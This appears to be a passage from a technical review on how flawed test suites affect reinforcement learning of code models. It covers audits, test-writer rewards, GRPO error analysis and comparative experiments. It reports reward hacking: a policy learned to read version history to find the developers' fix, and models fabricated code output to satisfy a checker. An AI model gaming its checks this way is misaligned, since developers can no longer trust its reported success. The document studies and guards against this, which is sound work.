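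Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing programs that recent models wrote for five benchmarks and rejected 1,545 of them (34.4%). The rate varied from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, which had only 28 passing programs. On DeepSWE it was 43.5%, far above the 0.9% that Rajan's stricter procedure confirmed. On SWE-bench Verified, the 7.6% was well below the 20% that SWE-ABS rejected. GPT-5.6-sol, the newer model that wrote the programs, may simply have made fewer mistakes, but the gap could also mean that SWE-ABS rejected some programs unfairly.

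### When one program's test judges the others

A full audit costs about $9 per program, judging by the savings that Yao and colleagues report for a cheaper version. In that version, a model first writes tests for obvious gaps in each task. The system then audits a randomly chosen passing program and runs any new tests on the task's other passing programs, repeating this up to three times. This cost $4,037 for 128 tasks, or about $32 per task, and caught 72.4% of the programs that the full audit had rejected.

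The method was tried on three benchmarks, and the table compares its results there with those of SWE-ABS. The last column shows how many of each method's rejections the full audit also made.

| Method | Programs rejected, out of 2,931 | Share of the full audit's 1,265 rejections found | Share of rejections the full audit shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-ABS | 248 | 9.9% | 50.4% |
| Tests for obvious gaps only | 345 | 13.4% | 49.3% |
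| Gaps, then audits with shared tests | 1,863 | 72.4% | 49.2% |

Tests written without seeing any attempts found only a small part of what the full audit found, while tests written after seeing a few real programs found far more.

But the last column shows a serious problem with using shared tests as a reward. The shared tests rejected about 947 programs that the full audit had accepted, or 57% of all those it accepted. Some of those programs may be wrong, since the full audit can miss faults, but Yao and colleagues mainly blame unclear task descriptions. In one DeepSWE task, a text window should keep scrolling to new entries only while the user is "following the end", which can reasonably be read in two ways. The reference follows one reading, and every passing program failed the resulting test. Used as a reward, that test would have given them all zero, even though the description allows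 what each of them did.

A developer can guard against this by running each new test on the other passing programs before adding it to the suite. If nearly all of those programs fail it, someone should reread the task description before deciding whether to keep the test, as with the tests that EvolveCoder's pass-rate rule removes.

Shared tests can also work well when the standard of proof is higher. Rajan wrote tests against the 12 DeepSWE patches confirmed as wrong, which came from eight tasks, and ran them on all 437 passing patches for those tasks. The tests rejected the original 12 and 19 others that nobody has reviewed. Even if all 19 were correct, the tests would have wrongly rejected less than 5% of the other patches.

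### Repeating the rounds

A policy keeps changing during training, so a test suite that rejects its current mistakes may accept later ones. It therefore makes sense to repeat the audit. In each round, the developer samples programs that recently earned a reward, looks for wrong ones, writes tests to reject them, and adds only the tests that the reference passes. *Probe to Generate* (2026), which uses variants of a program to guide new tests for repository benchmarks, also requires the reference to pass each added test, according to Rajan.

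In another version, one model tries to pass the tests without doing the task, and a second model repairs the tests after each successful attack. Rajan describes one such system, weak-to-strong verifier hardening, which reduced the success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 5 on the benchmark Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%. However, attack success measures only false accepts. A suite could reach 0% by rejecting everything, so each round also needs a fixed set of correct programs that must continue to pass. SessionFarmer's revisions showed the same trade-off in reverse, since loosening strict tests let more wrong patches through.

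It is hard to know when to stop tightening the check. If a developer audits 30 rewarded programs and finds none wrong, up to about 10% of all rewarded programs could still be wrong, because at that rate a sample of 30 would include no wrong programs about 4% of the time. Auditing 300 programs and finding none wrong would lower that limit to about 1%, but would take ten times as much work.

More rounds can't make up for gaps in the reference. If the task description requires something that the reference doesn't do, every test for that requirement fails on the reference and is discarded. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that it doesn't happen in the tasks they audit.

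### Running the test instead of asking a judge

A language model can read a new test and a wrong patch in seconds and predict whether the test will block the patch, without a working copy of the repository. In Rajan's repair runs, a judge from the same model family as the test writer predicted whether each new test would block its target patch, and Rajan then ran the tests to check the predictions.

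| What happened to tests that the judge endorsed | Without the reference check | With the reference check, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on the gold patch and failed on the wrong one, as the judge predicted | 5 | 26 |
| Failed on the gold patch | 14 | 0 |
| Passed on both patches | 0 | 16 |
| Gave no clear result | 5 | 26 |

Of the 61 endorsements that execution could settle, 31 were right. The reference check removed the most common error, but the judge was still wrong in 16 of the remaining 42 cases.

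Extra votes did not obviously help. The judge normally took a majority of three answers. In one run with the reference check it gave a single answer, and 9 of its 11 testable endorsements were right, compared with 17 of 31 in the two runs with three votes. These samples are too small to show that one vote is better, but they give no reason to use three.

The errors add up when a task needs several tests. Rajan counted a task as repaired only if the new tests blocked every wrong patch found for it. In the run without the reference check, the judge's verdicts implied that seven of the eight weak tasks had been repaired, but execution confirmed only one. In the first run with the check, the verdicts implied five repairs and execution confirmed two, although most of those tests were aimed at the wrong targets because the patch files had been mixed up.

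Eight tasks are a small sample, and a current model would probably judge better. But it would still be predicting a result that the developer can get by running the test. Rajan's later pipeline ran its tests throughout and ended with working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches.

Execution can show that a patch returns something different from the reference, but not whether the task requires the reference's answer. TestJack and Rajan's later audits both use a language model to judge that from the task description. In both, the model's judgment counts only after execution has shown a difference. The model can then accept the patch despite the difference, but it can't reject a patch on its own, so a pipeline that follows this order will never act on a bug that the model merely hallucinated.

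### Rewarding a model for tests that work

All these checks produce a result for each test, so they can also serve as a reward for a model that writes tests. That model will exploit weaknesses in its reward, just as a policy trained on the tests does. If the reward requires only that the reference pass, trivial tests receive the full reward.

Xu and colleagues train a single model to write both programs and tests, in two stages. Wang, Yang and colleagues also train the two skills together. In the first stage of Xu and colleagues' method, a test earns 1 if the reference solution C* gives the expected output, and 0 otherwise. A test copied from the examples in the problem description earns nothing. In the second stage, the model also sees a wrong program $C_{\text{wrong}}$ that it wrote recently, and its test must catch that program:

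$$R(I,O)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Exec}(C^*,I)=O \text{ and } \mathrm{Exec}(C_{\text{wrong}},I)\neq O\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The rule about copied examples still applies. Suppose the wrong program returns `n // k + 1`. In the first stage, `page_count(10, 3) == 4` and `page_count(9, 3) == 3` both earn 1. In the second, only `page_count(9, 3) == 3` earns 1, because the wrong program also returns 4 for `page_count(10, 3)`.

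The stages are necessary because a weak model almost never meets the second condition by luck. When Xu and colleagues used the second reward from the start, it stayed near zero for many steps, leaving the model almost nothing to learn from. They therefore switch to it only when about 75% of the model's tests agree with the reference. The wrong programs come from the last few training steps, so the targets change as the model improves. But the system treats a program as wrong only if it fails at least one existing test, so the model never practises on wrong programs that pass every existing test.

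The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model from early 2025. "One program" is the share of problems that a single attempt solves. "Best by own tests" is the share solved when the model writes 16 programs (32 on LiveCodeBench) and one test for each and submits the program that passes the most tests.

| Training | TACO: one program | TACO: best by own tests | LiveCodeBench: one program | LiveCodeBench: best by own tests |
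|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 18.7% | 28.6% | 43.0% |
| Imitating a larger model | 18.9% | 27.3% | 32.1% | 44.7% |
| Two-stage reward | 24.1% | 35.4% | 37.0% | 48.8% |

On TACO, the model's own tests added 4 points before training and 11 points after the two stages, which suggests the tests got much better. On LiveCodeBench, they added 14 points before and 12 after. This is weaker evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show that the tests got worse, because a model that writes better programs has fewer failures that tests could help it avoid. Xu and colleagues also trained a smaller model only to write programs, and its own tests then added little.

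Choosing the best of several programs is also more forgiving than paying a reward. Let α be the share of tests that wrongly fail the reference, and δ the chance that a test passes the reference and catches a given wrong program, taking the hardest one to catch. Xu and colleagues prove that, with N programs and K independent tests, and δ greater than α, the chance of choosing a wrong program is at most

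$$(N-1)\,e^{-K(\delta-\alpha)^2/2}$$

provided at least one program is correct. Some wrong tests do no lasting damage here, because good tests can outvote them. With 16 programs and a gap of 0.3 between δ and α, about 127 tests bring the limit below 5%. Under the usual all-or-nothing reward, a single wrong test gives zero to every correct program. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by paying the program writer only for passing the dataset's own tests, so their results don't show what would happen if the generated tests paid the reward.

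### Rewards based on many patches

A test that catches one wrong program may still reject correct ones. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, address this for repository bugs by running each set of generated tests on up to eight patches as well as on the buggy and fixed versions. The official tests determine which of those patches are correct. The score is the balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares:

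$$\tfrac12\left(\text{correct patches accepted}+\text{incorrect patches rejected}\right)$$

The reward depends on a test's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on correct patches and its accuracy on incorrect ones. Averaging the two keeps the larger group from dominating the score. Suppose only one of the eight patches is correct, and a test rejects all eight because it accepts only the reference's exact behaviour. It judges 87.5% of the patches correctly, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%.

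| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid test submitted | −0.2 |
| Valid test that fails the two-sided check | 0 |
| Passes the check, balanced accuracy below 80% | 0.2 |
| Passes the check, balanced accuracy from 80% to below 100% | 0.5 |
| Passes the check and judges every patch correctly | 1.0 |

If a crash in the testing system affects any of the patches, the attempt doesn't count in training. An attempt loses half its reward if it runs more than eight steps longer than the shortest one in its group. When the patches for a task are all correct or all buggy, balanced accuracy can't exceed 50%, so the highest possible reward is 0.2.

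With only eight patches, a suite that has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each one would get all eight right 43% of the time and receive the full reward. But the rule is still much better than the two-sided check alone, which would give the same reward to every test that passes it.

Tao and colleagues first trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate a stronger model's test writing, then trained it with this reward. The share of tasks for which its tests passed the two-sided check rose from 22.2% to 62.2%. A second copy of the model repairs code, using the generated tests as feedback. It can revise its patch up to five times if the tests fail, but can't change the tests. The table shows how many SWE-bench Verified tasks this second copy solved.

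| Repair model | Source of the tests | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No tests | 61.2% |
| Original | Original Qwen model | 57.3% |
| Original | GPT-5.6-sol | 65.3% |
| Trained for repair | No tests | 68.3% |
| Trained for repair | Trained Qwen model | 72.6% |

Bad tests lowered the original repair model's score by about four points compared with using no tests. Tests from the trained test writer raised the trained repair model's score by about four points, though Tao and colleagues acknowledge that part of that gain may come from the extra attempts. No gold patch was available at this stage, so the only requirement was that a test fail on the buggy code. The trained writer's tests were still useful, even though more than a third of the tasks had no test that would have passed the full check.

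Mutants are easier to obtain than the labelled patches this reward needs, and they also supply wrong programs. MIST-RL, by Zhu and colleagues, rewards a test only for catching mutants that earlier tests in the suite missed. Once a suite contains `page_count(10, 3) == 4`, adding `page_count(11, 3) == 4` would get no reward for catching `n // k` again. This discourages padding, and the small model whose tests killed far more mutants than CodeRM-8B's was trained with this reward. But like any mutation score, it ignores false rejects, so it can't replace correct patches from other authors.

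Fine-tuning can also reduce both errors at once. In SWEPatchTest, Lu and colleagues report that fine-tuning tripled joint validity, a strict measure of whether a test suite accepts the correct patches and rejects the incorrect ones. The best agent without fine-tuning reached only 9% on that benchmark.

### What to adopt first

With a limited budget, it makes sense to start with the steps that need only computing time:

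1. Run every generated test on the reference and on the wrong program it is meant to catch. Count errors and skipped tests as failures, and don't accept a judge's prediction in place of a run.
2. Run the surviving suites on every other correct program already available. Read any test that rejects one of them.
3. Ask a strong model for more tests, first from the task description and the reference, then against wrong variants of the fix. At SWE-ABS's prices this would cost about $2,500 for 1,000 tasks. Someone should also look for overspecified tests, which SWE-ABS left in about one task in ten.
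4. During training, audit a random sample of the programs that earned a reward. At about $9 each, 100 audits would cost $900. Try every new test on other passing programs before adding it.
5. Train a specialised test writer only if the project needs tests for many thousands of tasks and has enough labelled patches to reward it properly.

The policy's success rate can change this order. If it solves only one task in twenty, most of its rewards may go to wrong programs, so the audit should come before the general search for more tests. If it already solves most tasks, false accepts are a smaller share of its rewards, and the money is probably better spent finding more independent correct programs for the second step.

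## What the remaining errors do in training

Under GRPO, a program's score depends on the other programs in its group, so the same false accept or false reject can do far more harm in one group than in another.

### One false accept and one false reject

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for a task and three are correct. The tests reject one of the correct programs and accept one of the wrong ones, so three programs still receive a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. These values give the scores below, usually called advantages.

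| Programs | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 2 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Correct but rejected | 1 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Wrong but accepted | 1 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Wrong and rejected | 4 | 0 | −0.77 |

Training favours the accepted wrong program as strongly as each accepted correct one, and it makes the rejected correct program less likely. The net effect of the group still favours correct programs. The advantages of the three correct programs add up to 1.81, compared with 3.87 under perfect tests, so the push towards correct programs is 47% as strong.

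On a hard task, all eight programs may be wrong. Perfect tests would give them all the same reward, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. If the tests accept one, its advantage is +2.65, which teaches the policy something wrong. If instead one program is correct and the tests reject it, all eight score zero and the policy again learns nothing, so false rejects on hard tasks mostly waste computing time. They do more damage on easy tasks. If all eight programs are correct and the tests reject one, its advantage is −2.65.

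### Partial credit

All these rewards are all-or-nothing. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed instead gives some protection against overspecified tests. Suppose one test in a suite of ten requires an error message that isn't in the task description, so every program fails it. With all-or-nothing rewards, every program gets zero. With partial credit, a correct program gets 0.9 and a program that fails three other tests gets 0.6. Every program loses the same 0.1, and GRPO removes this loss when it subtracts the average reward.

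Partial credit also rewards wrong programs. Suppose none of the eight programs is correct, but three pass nine tests and five pass eight. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the first three an advantage of +1.29 and the others −0.77, the same as if the three were correct. This may help if passing more tests is a step towards a correct solution, but it may also lead the policy to a program that handles every easy case but never the hard one.

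One compromise is to keep the partial credit small, as RobustTests does. Another is to skip dividing by the standard deviation, so that a reward difference of 0.1 stays small. *Arctic-SWE* skips this division, although its rewards are all-or-nothing.

### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

Some errors are random. A test might time out on a busy machine, for example, and pass the same program a minute later. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what such errors do to GRPO. Let a be the share of correct programs that the tests accept and b the share of wrong programs that they accept. The result depends mainly on the difference,

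$$J=a-b$$

In the group of eight above, a is 2/3 and b is 1/5, so J is 0.47, which is the 47% calculated from the advantages. If p is the share of the policy's programs that are wrong, Rad and colleagues' simplest model gives its rate of change as

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong programs become rarer until they disappear. If J is zero, the policy doesn't improve, and if J is negative, it gets worse. Errors that leave J positive slow learning down but don't change where it ends. With J at 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps.

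This result makes the error rates in SWEPatchTest less worrying. GPT-5.6-sol's suites accepted 50% of the correct patches and at most 11% of the incorrect ones. The difference between these rates, J, is about 0.39, so training would take about 2.6 times as many steps as with error-free tests. Even a policy that is right only 5% of the time can improve, although most of its rewards would go to wrong programs.

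False rejects slow training most near the end. In the model, if the tests accept every correct program, the share of wrong programs eventually falls in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of training steps. With any false rejects, it falls only in proportion to 1/n. By that stage nearly all the programs are correct, so most zero rewards go to correct programs that the tests wrongly rejected.

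Rad and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial errors. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as the theory predicts.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested random errors on a larger model, Qwen3 8B. They trained it on 374 MBPP problems with three tests each, using the fraction of tests passed as the reward. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, there was a fixed probability that they reversed every test result for that problem's whole group of programs. Without errors, the trained model scored 89.0% on 90 other problems. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one point, reversing 30% lowered it by two points, and reversing 40% lowered it substantially. The 95% interval for the change at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain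 of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than one point.

Reversing whole groups may be a fairly mild error, because it still separates the passing programs in each group from the failing ones. Plesner and colleagues reversed results at a 10% rate and got a final score of 85.2% when they reversed individual test results and 88.3% when they reversed whole groups, compared with 88.4% without errors. The 85.2% comes from only two runs, but individual errors are closer to what imperfect tests produce.

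### Errors that repeat every time

The theory assumes that an error depends only on whether the program is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on reward errors, states the same condition for its version of the formula. Weak tests don't meet this condition. If a suite for `page_count` lacks a test like B, the suite accepts `n // k + 1` every time the policy writes it and rejects `n // k` every time.

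Suppose that 20% of a policy's programs are correct, 8% contain one mistake that the tests always miss, and 72% contain mistakes that the tests always catch. The tests accept only 10% of the wrong programs, so J is 0.9. But correct programs and programs with the missed mistake get the same advantage. If training increases both in proportion, programs that fail the tests disappear and the policy ends up correct 71% of the time. The tests now accept every wrong program it writes, so J is zero, and learning stops because every program gets full reward.

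The outcome could be worse than 71%. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several kinds of correct program earn the same reward, the one most common at the start eventually replaces the others. If this also applied to a mistake that the tests always miss, the mistake could replace every correct approach whenever it started out more common than any single one of them.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested the effect of repeated errors by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They could check every answer exactly, so they knew which rewards were wrong.

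| Error added to the checker | Effect on the share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Levelled off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levelled off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Fell almost to zero |

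The models learned to avoid the rejected format, so those false rejects did no lasting damage. They also learned to exploit the false accepts. When the checker accepted nearly right answers, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, which left the models little reason to improve. The two trigger words had different effects because a model could begin with "Certainly!" and still do the arithmetic properly, but to use the word "python", the models wrote code that was never run and made up its output.

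The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers.

In a less controlled programming experiment, Plesner and colleagues replaced the program that ran the tests with a language-model judge that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score fell from 90.0% to 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and to 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. These are single runs, and the smaller judge was also less accurate overall. But a judge's mistakes depend on the code it reads, so similar programs can benefit from the same mistake.

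A unit test that misses unusual inputs is most like the checker that accepts nearly right answers. However, the checker in Egashira and colleagues' experiment had the same weakness on every problem, so the models could learn one habit that was always rewarded. The gaps in a collection of coding tests usually differ from task to task, so a policy that learns to write `n // k + 1` for `page_count` gains nothing from it on a task about dates.

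### A preregistered experiment on real tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of errors already present in a widely used test suite. Before training began, Zhang preregistered the design of the main comparison (published in July 2026) and the rule that a loss of 1.5 percentage points would count as harmful.

Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 400 steps on the same 250 MBPP tasks, using groups of eight programs. Zhang rewarded one copy using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using only the extra tests in MBPP+, about 105 per task. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds, then reran the whole experiment on two other models, with 1.3 billion and 1 billion parameters.

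Zhang used the extra tests to score both trained copies of the model on 292 tasks that neither had seen. The copy trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The 95% upper confidence limit on the gap was 0.75 points, half of what Zhang had defined as harmful. On the training tasks, however, the weaker tests gave 8.37 points more reward. Someone who compared the two runs by reward would have wrongly concluded that the weaker tests produced a clearly better model.

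Zhang treated a program as a false accept if it passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. The main model produced 2,821 of these. Zhang checked them all against written rules and confirmed 47.57% as wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. In other cases the extra tests were at fault, an input broke the task's rules, or a correct program ran out of time. The confirmed share was 68.84% under the first version of the rules and fell as Zhang found more of these cases. For the two other models, the confirmed share was 45.37% and 62.78%. Zhang fixed the analysis in advance for the main comparison but not for this part, which was exploratory.

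The small gap between the two copies therefore partly reflects different kinds of test errors. The original tests accepted more incorrect programs, but the extra tests rejected some correct ones, which may have offset part of the extra tests' advantage.

Training also produced only a small improvement that weak tests could have reduced. Scores rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 on the HumanEval+ tasks, or about 2 points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. The result rules out a large absolute loss, but weak tests may still have kept the policy from learning a sizeable share of what it could have learned.

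### Selection rather than learning

Zhang attributes the small effect to the models learning no new mistakes from the weak tests, which only selected mistakes they already made. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model before training and flagged the tasks where programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This predicted quite accurately where false accepts would appear in training (rank correlation 0.80). On the 77 flagged tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false accepts, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

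The mistakes also predated training. Zhang examined 11 wrong outputs that recurred among the false accepts, and 9 of them were at least as common among the untrained models' false accepts as among the trained models'. On the largest of these recurring problems, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on a single program that would pass.

False accepts made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within chance. Their share should have risen if the policy had been learning to exploit the tests. It could stay flat because GRPO gives equal advantages to correct programs and false accepts in the same group, so it doesn't favor one over the other.

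GRPO does favour wrong programs when they are the only ones that pass. That happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, depending on the model, and this share didn't grow either. To see whether 400 steps were too few, Zhang trained the two smaller models for 800 steps with three seeds each and again found no growth. The result is convincing for only one of them, because the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points in the other.

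Training with weaker tests may harm performance on particular tasks. On 47 unseen tasks with weak original tests, the main model did 1.60 points better after training with the stronger tests, and on the remaining MBPP tasks there was almost no difference. But the 1.3-billion-parameter model did 1.39 points better with the weaker tests, so the first result may be chance. Zhang makes no claim about larger models, longer tasks or much longer training.

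### Larger gains from better tests

HardTestGen's comparison used harder problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same 5,000 or so contest problems, once with the older TACO tests and once with HardTestGen's, using GRPO and all-or-nothing rewards both times. On 105 other problems, pass@1 (the chance that a single program is correct) was 38.48% before training, 36.95% after training with TACO's tests and 39.42% after training with HardTestGen's.

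The two trained models differ by 2.47 points, or fewer than three problems out of 105, and each result comes from one training run. In a related experiment, He and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on its own programs. Training on a random mixture of correct and incorrect programs gave a pass@1 of 32.75%, lower than the 34.00% from training only on incorrect ones. There is no obvious reason why including correct programs would lower the score, so differences of one or two points may well be noise.

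The evidence is stronger when each model gets ten attempts per problem. The model trained with HardTestGen's tests then solved about 68 of the 105 problems, compared with 60 for the model trained with TACO's and 59 for the untrained model.

*Arctic-SWE*, which used repository tasks, changed only the tests. A language model looked for weak tests by writing plausible wrong patches and running them. In 5,351 of 17,861 tasks that had already passed the two-sided check, such a patch earned the full reward. An agent then strengthened the tests, adding only requirements that followed from the issue or from established public behaviour. Each new suite also had to pass the two-sided check.

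The resulting 4,889 tasks each had an original and a strengthened test suite. Qwen3.5-4B was trained on each version, and the policy trained with the stronger tests did better at every checkpoint both runs reached. It solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the policy trained with the original tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps.

Progress on the training tasks looked slower with the stronger tests. After 250 steps, the policy trained with them passed all eight attempts on 29.0% of the tasks, compared with 40.9% for the policy trained with the original tests. Some of the successes under the original tests were probably false, but the gap doesn't measure exactly how many because the two policies wrote different programs.

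### Why the effects differ

| Experiment | Model | Training tasks | Result with weaker tests | Result with stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 1.5 billion parameters | Short Python functions | Within 0.75 points of the stronger tests | 0.20 points ahead |
| HardTestGen | 4 billion | Contest problems | 36.95% | 39.42% |
| Arctic-SWE | 4 billion | Repository bugs | At most 55.5% by step 350 | 59.1% at step 200 |

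The results probably differ partly because the training sets had different shares of weak tests. Zhang's was an ordinary mixture in which most tasks had no detectable false accepts, while every task in the Arctic-SWE comparison had a suite known to accept a plausible wrong patch. Strengthening tests should help less in an ordinary training set, because many of its tasks wouldn't need it.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. A wrong program for a short function may fail only on an empty list, so a model that learns from it still learns mostly good code, whereas a wrong patch for a repository bug may leave the bug in place. Hard tasks also produce more groups in which no program is correct. If the tests wrongly accept a single program in such a group, it receives a large advantage, and no correct program is rewarded alongside it.

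Model size could matter too, since a more capable policy can find more ways to pass a weak test. But these models are all small, and the experiments also differ in their tasks, tests and length of training, so no result here isolates the effect of size. EvolveCoder gained about 2.4 points from better tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, and RobustTests gained about the same with a 32-billion-parameter model, which doesn't suggest that size alone explains much.

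False rejects probably help explain both training results. Among correct programs written by a 7-billion-parameter model, TACO's tests accepted 79% on average and HardTestGen's accepted 92%. HardTestGen therefore reduced false rejects as well as false accepts, so its training result can't be credited to fewer false accepts alone. Zhang's stronger tests reduced false accepts but probably increased false rejects.

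Some of the remaining differences could be due to chance. Two Arctic-SWE runs with the same settings can differ by about two points. The gap between the two sets of tests was larger, at least 3.6 points at every shared checkpoint, but most of the project's comparisons used a single run. Zhang's results are more reliable because they come from five seeds, though that is too few to detect a gap much smaller than 1.5 points with confidence.

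Most plausibly, weak tests do little damage when they are a minority and the policy's mistakes are minor, and more damage when they are common and the tasks are hard. Repeating the Arctic-SWE comparison with several seeds and a normal mixture of tasks would test this directly.

### When the policy learns to cheat

A policy can learn to exploit its reward if one trick works on many tasks. Arctic-SWE's repositories originally contained their full version history, including the developers' fix. In one training run with a 9-billion-parameter model, the share of attempts using a command that could reveal later versions of the code rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% at step 200. Attempts that used it earned about 0.30 more reward on average. Arctic-SWE removed the later history from the repositories to prevent this.

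Selection explains Zhang's flat line more easily than it explains a rise from 5% to 99%. The model could already produce the command, and training kept reinforcing it because it earned reward on task after task. A weak test for one function doesn't give the model a trick that works across tasks.

Zhang cites a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that a model which learns to exploit its rewards can go on to misbehave much more broadly. The programs in Zhang's experiment, however, looked like honest attempts with a bug, and a search for signs of cheating found none. Rewarding such a program reinforces a mistake, but it doesn't give the model an example of deceiving its developers or getting around a check. Zhang suggests that the difference between exploitation and ordinary error matters for whether the model misbehaves more broadly, but did not test this.

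The distinction may not last throughout training. With the single test `page_count(10, 3) == 4`, a policy might first earn rewards for `n // k + 1`, a natural mistake. Later it might learn to look for example values in the task and return them without computing anything. That habit is much closer to cheating, and it would work on many tasks with weak tests.

### What to watch during training

The training reward is a poor indicator of whether a policy is getting worse. In Zhang's experiment, weak tests raised the reward, but the trained models were no better. In a longer Arctic-SWE run, the policy's score on SWE-bench Verified fell by 8.6 points between steps 250 and 450, while the training reward barely changed. The score fell because the policy forgot how to solve some tasks. The system had stopped testing it on tasks it had mastered and counted them as solved, although its success on a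 sample of them later fell from 95% to 85%. Developers should therefore score checkpoints on tasks outside the training set, using tests that are never used for rewards, and occasionally retest tasks the policy used to solve.

The easiest precaution is to check the tests before training. A developer can sample 16 programs per task from the untrained model, as Zhang did, and compare the weak tests' results with those of a stronger suite. The problems are likely to be concentrated in a few tasks. In Zhang's data, 18 of the 250 tasks accounted for about half of the false accepts. Someone should read the failures before changing anything, because the stronger suite may be wrong.

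During training, the developer should repeat this comparison on programs the policy has just written, because programs saved from the start of training won't show whether the policy is moving towards mistakes that the tests miss. The first comparison should come early, since Egashira and colleagues' models exploited a faulty checker within about 50 steps. For each task, the developer should track the share of rewarded programs that fail the stronger tests, because a low average across tasks can hide a few where nearly every rewarded program is wrong.

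Groups in which every program gets the same reward are also worth checking. Early in an Arctic-SWE run on unfiltered tasks, 35% of attempts belonged to groups where all eight failed. Many of those tasks were probably too hard, but running a few independently written correct programs against their tests would reveal any that are overspecified.

The attempts are also worth searching for repeated behaviour unrelated to solving the task, such as reading version history, opening test files or returning values copied from the examples. A sudden increase in any of these is a good reason to stop the run and fix the environment, even if the score on unseen tasks is still rising.
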